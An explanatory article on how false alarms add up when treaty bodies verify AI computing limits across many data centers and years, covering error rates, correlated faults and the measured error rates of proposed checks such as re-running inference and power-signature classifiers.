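# False alarms that accumulate across many sites and years of treaty verification

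## What a verification check is and how it can raise a false alarm

Verification in arms control means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Each party declares what it has, such as the missiles at a base or the uranium in a store, and someone else checks the declaration against inspectors' observations and instrument readings. Instruments are never exact, so the two rarely match perfectly, and the verifiers have to decide how large a mismatch to question. Sometimes they will question a party that has kept every rule, which is a false alarm. A regime that runs the same check at a thousand sites every month will raise false alarms even if everyone complies, so the parties need to know beforehand roughly how many to expect.

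For most of its history, this problem concerned nuclear inspectors and seismologists. It now also arises with artificial intelligence, because several research groups have worked out how states might limit the most powerful systems by treaty and check each other's compliance.

### Who checks whom

In a two-party agreement, the parties usually inspect each other. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases. Treaties with many members tend to assign inspections to an international body. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency account for nuclear material in states that have renounced nuclear weapons.

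The AI proposals borrow from both. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, mostly consider a bilateral deal between the United States and China, in which each checks the other's compliance and each could put a state's resources into cheating. In a later proposal from the same institute, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), the two countries lead a wider coalition. Its members would restrict dangerous AI research and cap the scale of training, the long computation on specialised chips that produces an AI model. In either design the monitored party is a state, but companies own many of the buildings, so a government would have to answer for records that a private operator keeps.

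### What inspectors would look at

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts by turning governance goals into concrete claims, because a rule is only as useful as the claim it lets someone check. Inspectors can check a claim such as "This data center holds 20,000 chips, and they did the following work in March," but they cannot check a promise to develop AI responsibly.

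The first step is to count and locate the chips. In the low-tech method Scher and Thiergart describe, international inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. In the high-tech version, each chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the response times show roughly where it is. The chip signs its answers with a secret key, so anyone who extracts the key can fake the location.

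A verifier also has to check what the chips did. For this, Scher and Thiergart mainly propose "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of every workload (a job that the chips run), and the verifier tests it, for instance by re-running parts of the declared jobs in a data center that both sides trust. The site passes if the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart concede that this last step is hard to justify for most methods of classifying workloads.

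Undeclared sites are even harder to check. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for hidden buildings, partly because few companies make the chips and partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many locations. Spreading out a run also makes inspection harder. Groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, so a treaty may have to cover fairly small data centers.

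*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) organises all this into six layers. Each layer could verify compliance alone if fully built, and together the layers would compensate for one another's failures.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness, per Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; states may need to replace insecure chips |
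| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether declared work adds up to the site's total | Likely needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal |
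| Interviews | Inspectors question personnel and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence on their own | Third parties struggle to confirm it |

The technical layers produce measurements, which a verifier can compare with a threshold. From here on, a check means comparing one measurement with one threshold, for one site or chip in one period. Informants and interviews produce testimony, which can also lead to false accusations, but nobody can calculate an error rate for an informant the way one can for a meter.

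Baker and colleagues are optimistic about the long run, but they say that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices, and that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until the research advances a good deal. Their text is a working paper that had not been peer reviewed.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents. After a summit in Washington in late September, each government published a text, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In them, the governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, for which the White House prefers the term "super intelligence", and promise a bilateral channel for reporting AI incidents. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel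 for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree how serious an incident must be before one side notifies the other. Setting that threshold too low would produce many trivial notifications, and setting it too high would mean that important incidents go unreported.

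Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Back in Washington, Trump announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain, when negotiators would draft them or how they would apply. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. None of these announcements provides for inspectors to enter data centers.

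Other kinds of binding AI treaties exist. The Council of Europe opened a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in 2024, but it has no system for inspecting chips. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed a treaty in July 2026 to create an intergovernmental AI body. Talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva have gone more slowly. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in November the participants gave themselves until 2028 to work on a possible accord, without committing to binding rules.

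Outside auditors may reach American AI companies before any foreign inspector does. Six of these companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and its timetable requires each to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. The accord is domestic, though, and the auditors will work for the companies they examine. Treaty checks on AI computing are still proposals, so the parties could design the statistics of those checks before the first alarm.

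### A check as a statistical test

Suppose the operator of a data center declares that the site drew an average of 100 megawatts last month. The treaty body has its own meter on the supply line. The meter's monthly readings scatter around the true figure, with errors that follow the bell-shaped Gaussian curve and have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 2 megawatts.

The treaty body starts by assuming that the site complies and really did draw the 100 megawatts it declared. Statisticians call this assumption the null hypothesis. If the meter reads 103, the reading is 1.5 standard deviations above the declaration. The p-value of a reading is the probability of getting one at least that high if the null hypothesis is true. Under a Gaussian curve, the p-value is 6.7% for a reading of 103 and 0.6% for a reading of 105.

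The p-value of 0.6% is the probability that an innocent site would produce a reading at least this extreme, not the probability that the site is innocent. The probability that the site is guilty also depends on how common violations are, which the meter cannot measure.

Next the parties need to fix in advance a threshold above which a reading raises an alarm. Suppose they set it 2.33 standard deviations above the declared value, at about 104.7 megawatts. Readings from a compliant site will exceed it by chance in 1% of months. That 1% is the per-check false-alarm rate, written α.

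A check can also miss a real violation, and the chance of a miss depends on what the violator does. Suppose the operator secretly runs another 6 megawatts of equipment. If each chip takes about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that would power some 4,300 chips, not far below the 5,000 in Scher and Thiergart's example. The readings now scatter around 106 megawatts, and the check flags the site in 75% of months. This is the detection probability, the chance that the check flags a real violation of a stated size. The size must be stated because the same check has a detection probability of only 9% for a secret 2 megawatts.

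Moving the threshold shifts both numbers at once:

| Threshold above the declared 100 MW | α | Detection probability, 4 MW hidden | Detection probability, 6 MW hidden | Detection probability, 8 MW hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 MW (1.64 standard deviations) | 5% | 64% | 91% | 99% |
| 4.7 MW (2.33 standard deviations) | 1% | 37% | 75% | 95% |
| 6.2 MW (3.09 standard deviations) | 0.1% | 14% | 46% | 82% |

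With this meter, any reduction in false alarms means missing more violations. A more precise meter can catch more violations without raising more false alarms. If its standard deviation is halved to 1 megawatt and α stays at 1%, the check catches the hidden 6 megawatts almost every time.

Repeating the check also helps the inspectors. If the errors in different months are independent, a violator who runs the extra 6 megawatts for three months has less than a 2% chance of escaping all three checks. But more checks also give compliant sites more chances to set off a false alarm.

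The 1% false alarm rate holds only if the parties have described the noise correctly. A meter that always reads 2 megawatts too high would flag this compliant site in about 9% of months for as long as the error lasted. The test flags only high power readings, because extra power suggests extra work. A chip count would instead be tested for a shortfall, which could mean that someone has moved chips elsewhere. In a search for undeclared sites, the null hypothesis becomes "there is no hidden data center in this area", and no declaration fixes how many areas the searchers will examine.

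### Flag, inquiry and accusation

A reading above the threshold automatically produces a flag, but it has no legal meaning. Someone then decides whether to send an inquiry, which asks the monitored party to explain the flag. A party or the treaty body might make an accusation, a formal claim that a violation has occurred, but only if the answers are unsatisfactory. People outside the field call all three "alarms", which hides a large difference in the harm each does when it is wrong.

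A false alarm takes up analysts' time. They may find the explanation in data they already hold, and the monitored party may never hear about the alarm.

When a government receives a false inquiry, it must go to the operator, who must open logs and perhaps let outsiders re-run a workload. Those are the records AI companies guard most closely, and a disclosure cannot be undone. Baker and colleagues list the exposure of sensitive information among the harms that verification could cause without adequate restraint. Pointless inquiries also reduce goodwill, so a government that has answered thirty of them may answer the next one late or refuse.

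In nuclear non-proliferation, as Baker and colleagues point out, inspectors can presume that a party that refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation, and a treaty could define the refusal itself as a procedural breach. So noise in a meter could lead an exasperated government to refuse cooperation and commit a real breach, even at a site with no hidden chips.

A false accusation does the most damage. The accused government learns that complying did not protect it. Other parties that believe the charge may suspend their own obligations, and a treaty is hard to restore once it has lost a major member. Fewer parties will also believe the accuser's next accusation, even if it is true.

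The false-alarm rate α applies only to flags. The follow-up determines how many false flags lead to false inquiries or accusations. A treaty can therefore set a sensitive threshold for flags and still require much stronger evidence for an accusation, since parties might tolerate a hundred false flags a year but not two false accusations.

### The reference example

Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 declared data centers and the treaty body checks each one once a month for ten years. That makes 12,000 checks a year and 120,000 over the life of the treaty.

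A thousand sites is a plausible number. Published estimates of the number of data centers above 10 megawatts range from 335 to 1,325. Those estimates are only a rough guide, because a data center's power capacity doesn't show whether it holds AI chips, and a treaty meant to cover distributed training might include sites below 10 megawatts. Monthly checks would examine any large-scale run more than once, since Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips running for multiple months. A ten-year period matches the original term of New START.

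If anything, the number of checks in this example is low. It assumes one check per site per month, but a regime with several technical layers would run several, and one that tracked chips individually would run thousands. Even at one check a month, the power meter's 1% false alarm rate would produce about 1,200 false flags over 120,000 checks if every site complied.

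## How small error rates add up over sites and years

The total of 1,200 false flags is an average, so the parties can't use it alone to work out how likely they are to go a month or a decade without a false flag. They need a second formula for that, which, unlike the multiplication behind the average, assumes that the checks err independently of one another.

### The expected number of false flags

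The expected number of false flags in m checks of compliant sites, each with false-alarm rate α, is m × α. To derive this, each check is scored 1 if it flags the site and 0 if it doesn't. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the score averages 0.01. The number of false flags is the sum of the scores, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages.

That argument doesn't require the errors to be independent. Two meters that always err in the same month still each add 0.01 to the average number of false alarms. Gordon, Glazko and colleagues (2007) give the proof for any kind of dependence in *Control of the mean number of false discoveries, Bonferroni and stability*. They were studying genetics, where one experiment can test thousands of genes and a small error rate per gene adds up in the same way.

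If the checks have different false-alarm rates, the parties add up the individual rates. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 power meters read 2 megawatts too high, and each therefore flags its compliant site in 9% of months instead of 1%. Over ten years those 50 meters produce 540 false flags and the other 950 produce 1,140. The total rises from 1,200 to 1,680, and 5% of the meters cause about a third of the false flags.

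The expected number of false flags falls in proportion to α. At an α of 0.1%, the reference example would produce about 120 false flags in ten years, or one a month on average. To expect only one in ten years, the parties would need an α of 1 in 120,000, or about 0.0008%.

### The chance of at least one

One site, checked monthly for ten years at α = 1%, has an expected 1.2 false flags. The chance that it has at least one can't be 120%, so multiplying doesn't work here. Instead, start from the chance that nothing happens. Each check stays quiet with probability 0.99, and if the checks are independent, all 120 stay quiet with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself 120 times, which is 30%. The site therefore has a 70% chance of at least one false flag. For m checks the chance is

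1 − (1 − α)^m

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false flag in a "family" of checks, meaning whatever set the parties have in mind. For all 1,000 sites in a single month, this rate is so close to 1 that only about one month in 23,000 would pass without a false flag.

When m is large and α is small, the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives a simpler formula that is almost exact. If λ is the expected number of false flags, m × α, then the chance of no false flags is close to e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718, and the chance of exactly k of them is close to e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. These chances depend only on λ, so a thousand sites for ten years and ten thousand sites for one year give the same answer.

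The table applies this to the reference example. Its last column shows where each rate would put the threshold on the power meter.

| Per-check rate α | Expected false flags in ten years | Chance of at least one in ten years | Meter threshold above the declared value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,200 | practically certain | 4.7 MW |
| 0.1% | 120 | practically certain | 6.2 MW |
| 0.01% | 12 | 99.999% | 7.4 MW |
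| 8.3 in a million | 1 | 63% | 8.6 MW |
| 1 in a million | 0.12 | 11% | 9.5 MW |
| 4.3 in ten million | 0.05 | 5% | 9.8 MW |

A verification regime that averages one false flag per decade has a 63% chance of at least one in any given decade. About 37% of decades would have none, 37% exactly one, 18% two and 8% three or more. A diplomat who tells a parliament to expect "one a decade" should add that three would not be surprising.

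Reducing the chance of any false alarm to 5% requires an α of about 4 in ten million, roughly twenty times stricter than the rate that gives one false alarm on average. At that level, the expected number of false alarms is 0.051 and the chance of at least one is 0.050, so the two are nearly equal. Gordon and colleagues credit the statistician John Tukey with noticing this in 1953. They also note that the chance of any false alarm never exceeds the expected number, however the checks depend on one another. Negotiators who hold the expected number to 0.05 can therefore be sure that the chance is 5% or less.

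Rates this low are also hard to demonstrate. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single AI chip and built a monitor that raises an alarm when the current no longer matches the work the operator has declared. The monitor raised no alarms in just under half an hour of test recordings of a language model generating text. With so short a test, the true rate could still be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour, at 95% confidence.

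As a rule of thumb, n independent checks without a false flag show that α is below about 3/n. To show by experience that α is below 1 in 120,000, inspectors would need about 360,000 clean checks, three times as many as the treaty body performs in ten years. The parties would therefore have to trust a model of the noise, such as the Gaussian curve, in a range where they have hardly any readings to test it against.

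### One report a day from every chip

Some proposals would have the chips themselves report, which would make the number of checks very large. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Suppose each chip sends one report a day, and one in a million reports from compliant chips triggers a flag. That produces about 20 false flags a day, 7,400 a year and 74,000 in ten years. If each flag took an hour to review, three or four analysts could keep up. But if the treaty body sent an inquiry about every flag, governments would receive 7,400 requests a year about compliant chips.

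The 20.2 million figure probably measures computing power rather than the number of physical chips. It goes back to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset that uses "H100-equivalents", where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Newer chips count for more than one unit. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s. If the whole stock had that ratio, there would be about 8 million chips and 8 false flags a day. Many of the chips may also not have been running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation by then.

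However, a fixed α would produce more false flags every year unless the treaty also caps chip production, because the number of chips is growing. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. The number of chips grows more slowly because each generation is more powerful.

Error rates also vary widely between chips, which the one-in-a-million rate does not reflect. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) gives error rates for AI chips known to be defective, which return wrong results without warning. The median defective chip produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days of continuous running. If each wrong output spoiled that day's report, such a chip would cause a false flag on about 2% of days. About 900 such chips, or one chip in 22,000 overall, would cause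 as many false flags as all the healthy chips together. Because the same chips would be flagged repeatedly, a treaty body could halve the total by replacing them, without changing the threshold.

### What counts as one check

The parties choose which object and which period each check covers, and their choice changes the count by many orders of magnitude. Here are the ten-year totals for 1,000 sites, 20.2 million chips and two states:

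| One check for each | Checks in ten years | Expected false flags at α = 1% | α for one expected false flag in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and year | 20 | 0.2 | 1 in 20 |
| Site and year | 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Site and month | 120,000 | 1,200 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Site and day | 3.65 million | 36,500 | 1 in 3.65 million |
| Chip and day | 74 billion | 740 million | 1 in 74 billion |

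An error rate of 1% is ambiguous until the parties specify what it is a percentage of. A negotiator who has agreed to "a 1% false-alarm rate" may expect one mistaken finding against a state in a century, while the engineers are building a system that wrongly flags ten sites a month.

The state-year row also makes the problem look smaller than it is. Suppose each state has 500 sites, each checked 12 times a year, and the treaty body marks a state for the year if any check raises a flag. Each state's annual result then depends on 6,000 checks. At a false alarm rate of 1% per check, each state would have about 60 false flags a year, and the body would mark both states every year. To mark a compliant state in only 1% of years, the rate per check would have to be about 1.7 in a million.

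If the treaty body checks each site's average power over a whole year instead of month by month, it makes a twelfth as many checks. Random meter errors also partly cancel over twelve months, so the threshold can come down from 4.7 to about 1.3 megawatts at the same α. Yearly checks are better at catching a violator who runs extra equipment all year, but worse at catching one who runs 6 hidden megawatts for three months and then stops. Monthly checks have a 98% chance of catching that second violator at least once, while the yearly check has only a 61% chance, because the 6 megawatts average out to 1.5 over the year. Averaging also doesn't reduce the error of a meter that always reads 2 megawatts too high. The yearly check would flag a compliant site with such a meter in 87% of years, because the lower threshold is smaller than the meter's error.

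The count also depends on how small a site the treaty covers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, enough power for about 100 H100s. Checking all of them monthly for ten years would take 1.2 to 3.6 million checks and, at a 1% false-alarm rate, produce 12,000 to 36,000 false flags. Many of those buildings hold no AI chips, but some drafts would cover even smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the coalition treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s.

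Continuous monitors make the question harder because their data has no natural unit. Kimpson's monitor scores five-second windows of current. It wrongly flagged 0.1% of windows when the chip was idle and 0.6% when it was generating text. If each window counted as a check and the windows ran back to back, a single chip would produce about 17 false flags a day when idle and about 100 a day when busy. Kimpson therefore uses a persistence rule, under which an alarm starts only when three of five consecutive windows are flagged and ends after five unflagged ones. With that rule, the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

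In a variant of the experiment, Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings used to train the monitor to recognize permitted work. The monitor then spent 99.97% of the idle test period in alarm. It falsely flagged nearly 6,000 windows, but because the alarm rarely switched off, it started only four times. Kimpson reports both the number of alarms per hour and the share of time spent in alarm. If a treaty's rules had used only alarms per hour, this useless monitor would have appeared to raise fairly few false alarms.

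### Alarms that arrive together

Kimpson's single false alarm suggests that errors cluster. An alarm requires flags in three of five consecutive windows. If each window had an independent 0.1% chance of error, the chance of any alarm during the idle test period of more than eight hours would have been about one in three thousand. The monitor starts a new five-second window every second, so neighbouring windows share most of their data and tend to produce errors together.

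The same thing can happen across sites. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 sites use meters with identical firmware, the software built into the device, and that in 1% of months a fault in that firmware pushes all 300 readings over the threshold. Each of the other 700 sites has an independent 1% chance of a false flag each month. Every site still has an α of 1%, so the expected number of false flags is still 10 a month and 1,200 in ten years, the same as if all the sites were independent.

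What changes is the spread around that average. With 1,000 independent sites, 95% of decades would end with between about 1,130 and 1,270 false flags. With the shared firmware, the total depends mostly on how often the fault strikes:

| Times the fault strikes in ten years | Probability | Approximate total of false flags |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 840 |
| Once | 36% | 1,140 |
| Twice | 22% | 1,440 |
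| Three times or more | 12% | 1,740 or more |

Most months have about 7 false flags, but a month with the fault has about 307. The standard deviation of the ten-year total rises from about 35 to about 330.

Gordon and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated gene data. They ran 1,255 tests at a time, first with independent genes and then with a correlation of 0.4 between every pair, which they considered moderate. The correlation made the standard deviation of the number of discoveries about five times larger. Owen (2005), in *Variance of the number of false discoveries*, likewise warns that the expected number is easy to obtain but a variance formula that assumes independence is inadequate. Power meters may be correlated differently from genes, so a treaty body would have to estimate the correlation among its own instruments.

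The effect of the bursts depends on the wording of the treaty's limit. If the treaty allows "an average of no more than 1,200 false flags in ten years", the shared firmware makes no difference, because the average is the same. The parties could comply and still face 300 flags in one month. If the treaty instead requires the probability of a total above 1,300 to be at most 5%, independent sites comply, since their probability is about 0.2%. Sites with shared firmware do not, because two faults in ten years are enough to exceed 1,300, and the chance of two or more is 34%.

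Limiting the family-wise error rate, the chance of any false flag, can favor checks that fail at many sites at once, because the rate counts 300 false flags the same as one. Suppose α is 1 in 120,000, so that the parties expect one false flag in ten years. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 63%. If false flags instead come only from a firmware fault that hits 300 sites together, the same average means that the fault occurs about once in 300 decades, so the chance of any false flag in a given decade is about 0.3%. A treaty that capped this chance at 5% would reject the independent checks and accept the ones that fail 300 at a time.

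Negotiators who worry about bursts could limit the chance of many false flags instead. *Robustness of multiple testing procedures against dependence* (2009) covers the probability of at least k false rejections, for any k. In the firmware example, a sensible k might be 50 flags in one month. Sites with shared firmware would reach it at least once in 70% of decades, while independent sites would practically never reach it. A cruder bound, which holds under any dependence, is that the chance of k or more false flags is at most the expected number divided by k. With 10 expected a month, the chance of 50 or more in any month is at most 20%.

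A burst is often easier to explain than the same number of scattered flags, since one diagnosis can explain all 300. Until that diagnosis is made, though, a burst can look far worse. If one country bought all the affected meters, the other parties would see 300 of its sites cross the threshold in the same month, as they might in a coordinated violation. The parties could agree to count flags with a common cause as one event, but they would still need to examine each site. Otherwise a government could wait for a firmware failure and use it to hide violations at three of the sites.

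## What sets off false alarms in checks on AI computing

The power meter in the reference example has errors of a known size and shape. The checks that researchers have proposed for AI chips are messier, and a compliant site can fail each one for a different reason. The error rates that researchers have measured are mostly between 0.1% and a few percent. To keep false flags under a treaty to at most about one in ten years, the rates would have to be at least a hundred times lower.

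### Re-running a declared workload

Suppose an operator declares that its chips spent an hour on inference (answering users' questions with a particular language model) rather than training. The verifier takes some of the recorded questions and answers and repeats the computation on trusted chips. Even if the operator told the truth, the results often don't match exactly.

Rounding causes these false alarms. GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If the two small numbers are added first, the total is 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and even the number of other requests in progress. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which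 one model, with all deliberate randomness switched off, was asked the same question 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each one, it computes a score for every possible token, the software adds random numbers to the scores, and the token with the highest total comes next. The random numbers follow from a starting value called a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce them. Rounding then changes the outcome only when two tokens are nearly tied for the highest total. The verifier feeds the operator's whole answer through the model once and works out which token should have come at each position. This avoids generating a new answer, in which one changed token would alter everything after it. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*,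 use this method to look for stolen data hidden in a model's answers. They found that rounding leaves about 2% of tokens undetermined.

A small mismatch rate per token becomes a large one per answer. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) re-ran 250 honest answers from each of four models. Between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens differed, but between 41% and 87% of answers contained at least one mismatch. The mismatches also cluster. The model with the fewest averaged 0.83 per answer. If these had occurred independently, 56% of its answers would have contained at least one, but only 41% did.

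Karvonen and colleagues measure how far each of the operator's tokens scores below the token the verifier would have picked. This gap is zero if the two tokens match. The verifier averages the gaps over a batch of tokens and flags the batch if the average exceeds a threshold taken from honest runs.

They tested this on three models with 2,000 prompts, in nine set-ups per model. Some set-ups were honest but used different chips or software, and others departed from the declaration. One of the latter ran a compressed "4-bit" copy of the model, which needs less memory and could free up capacity at a site. For the most difficult model, batches of 300 tokens gave an AUC of 0.999 for telling the compressed copy from honest runs. The AUC is the chance that a random dishonest batch looks more suspicious than a random honest one. It covers every threshold, including those that would flag half of all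 honest batches. Over the thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest batches, the score was 0.977, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 1,000 tokens, it rose to 1.0000. A subtler change, which compressed only the model's working memory of the text, took 10,000 tokens to detect as reliably.

The false alarm rate also depends on how the verifier combines many answers. Rinberg and colleagues sort tokens into safe, suspicious and dangerous, and let each user of the method decide when dangerous tokens justify an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested a strict policy, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token, on streams of 250 honest answers. It raised a false alarm in 98.4% of streams for one model and in every stream for the other three. The 98.4% figure implies that about 1.6% of that model's answers, or four per stream on average, contained a dangerous token.

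The strict policy also missed all the simpler attacks in the test, because they hid data in tokens that looked plausible. A method that adds up weak evidence across answers raised no alarms on honest streams and caught all of those attacks, typically within 6 to 14 answers. It did much worse against attackers who knew the seed, and for one model it caught none of them.

### Errors that more data does not remove

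Averaging over more tokens reduces random noise, and checking four times as many tokens halves it. A systematic error, such as a power meter always reading 2 megawatts too high, stays the same size however many tokens the verifier checks.

Karvonen and colleagues found a systematic error as large as the effect of the cheating they were looking for. For the most difficult model, honest runs that used software from Hugging Face, a widely used supplier of AI tools, had an average gap of 0.06, while the compressed copy had an average gap of 0.05. Any threshold on the average that caught the compressed copy would therefore also flag the honest site every time. The two can be separated by the share of tokens that the verifier's settings would have excluded outright, which was 1.1% for the compressed copy and 0.2% for the Hugging Face runs. Karvonen and colleagues left those runs out of their main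 honest baseline and argued that users must decide whether such a difference is acceptable.

When an error is systematic, more data makes a false alarm more likely. Honest runs of the same model had an average gap of 0.00 (to two decimals) and a standard deviation of 0.02 on H200 chips, compared with an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.25 on the older A100 chips. If a verifier set the threshold from H200 runs alone and then checked 10,000 tokens from a compliant A100 site, the noise would nearly average out, so a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate on H200 chips would be below 0.006. The A100 site's average gap would exceed it almost every time.

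The parties could avoid false alarms caused by differences in chips and software by giving the verifier the same ones as the operator. When Karvonen and colleagues did this, detection was strong for all three models. The parties could instead set the threshold from a mixture of honest set-ups, but this makes the check less sensitive. With the mixture, Karvonen and colleagues could no longer use the average gap to detect a small change to the most difficult model's randomness setting, even after 10,000 tokens.

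Some false alarms come from faulty declarations. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that offer the same public model. Three scored well away from the reference. Two of those three used an older template for laying out conversations, with older standing instructions to the model, which probably explains much of the difference. A treaty declaration that named the model but not the template would produce the same kind of false alarm.

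Software bugs cause a related problem, because they can make a site depart from its declaration without anyone intending it. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the model's most likely tokens from being chosen. A verifier re-running those answers would have found a real mismatch that was not caused by cheating.

All these measurements concern inference, but training may matter more for a treaty. Each training step starts from the model the previous step produced, so rounding differences can build up over a run. A verifier would probably have to restart from saved copies of the model and re-run short stretches of training, and the error rates for inference don't apply to that.

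### Damaged records and silent monitors

Re-running only works if the verifier can trust the record of what the chips did. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes network taps that copy the data passing between chips and send the verifier only a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data that changes if any part of the data changes. The operator keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some records at random, and a sealed computer checks that they still match their hashes and fit the declared work.

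A hash comparison can't allow for small differences, so one bit that flips in storage causes a mismatch just as a forged record does. Cankaya notes that the same technical mismatch could come from a cosmic ray, a misjudgment by the evaluation software or a covert violation. If operators can always blame a malfunction, the check stops deterring anyone, but Cankaya also expects an agreement to collapse quickly if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. He wants the parties to test the system for its typical false positives before they rely on it.

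He also expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. At three million a day, a fault in one comparison per million would cause three false flags daily, while one fault per billion would cause about one false flag a year.

To catch random faults, Cankaya would have several devices from different suppliers compute each hash and compare results. If a bit flips in one device, the others still agree, so the one that differs is probably faulty. Comparing devices doesn't help if they all share a software error. The verifier could also ask for a separate hash of each small piece of a record. One damaged piece among a thousand good ones looks more like a disk error than a forgery, though a cheat could forge just one piece.

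The defective chips described earlier, which return wrong results without warning, cause a mismatch only when the verifier re-runs the job and gets the right answer. The hashes still match, because the tap copies the same wrong result that the operator stores.

Missing reports are also suspicious, since an operator with something to hide might switch the monitors off. But a dead chip, a loose cable or a power cut can stop reports too. Suppose a chip or its link breaks down once in five years on average. A compliant site with 20,000 chips has about 11 breakdowns a day, so a rule that flags any missing report would flag it every day. A rule that flags the site when 25 or more new breakdowns occur in a day would falsely flag it about once in 5,000 days, if the breakdowns are independent.

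Chip outages won't all be independent, because one failed network switch could silence hundreds of chips at once. The rate of false alarms would then depend on how often switches fail. Operators can work out the real failure rates from their repair logs, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, because a more generous limit on silent chips makes it easier to hide some.

### Telling training from inference

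Some proposals would use a classifier, a program fitted to examples, to decide from physical measurements whether a chip is training a model. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that training is particularly easy to recognize by the update at the end of each step, when the chip adjusts the model's numbers. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses the chip's own readings of its power, temperature and activity. Kimpson fitted the current monitor described in the last section only to recordings of declared work, without any examples of training.

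| Experiment | Sample | Errors on permitted work | Detection of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp: current into one H200 chip | 930 five-second recordings from 17 language models and 25 other programs, plus 680 recordings of disguised training | Not separated: 97% overall accuracy on models the classifier had not seen | At least 99% for three of four disguises |
| Rahman and Tajdari: the chip's own readings, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU | 3.06% flagged as training | 98.9% |
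| Kimpson: current into one H200 chip | 23.4 hours of recordings | 0.1% of five-second windows when idle, 0.6% when generating text | At least 99.9% of windows |

An accuracy of 97% means that the classifier got about 28 of the 930 recordings wrong. Those mistakes could be mostly training that it missed or mostly innocent work that it flagged. Only the second kind matters at a compliant site, so accuracy alone doesn't give the false-alarm rate, which Rahman and Tajdari report separately. If the treaty body ran their classifier once per site each month, a rate of 3.06% would produce about 3,700 false flags in the reference example. The researchers note that the threshold can be adjusted, and expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false positives than a cloud company would.

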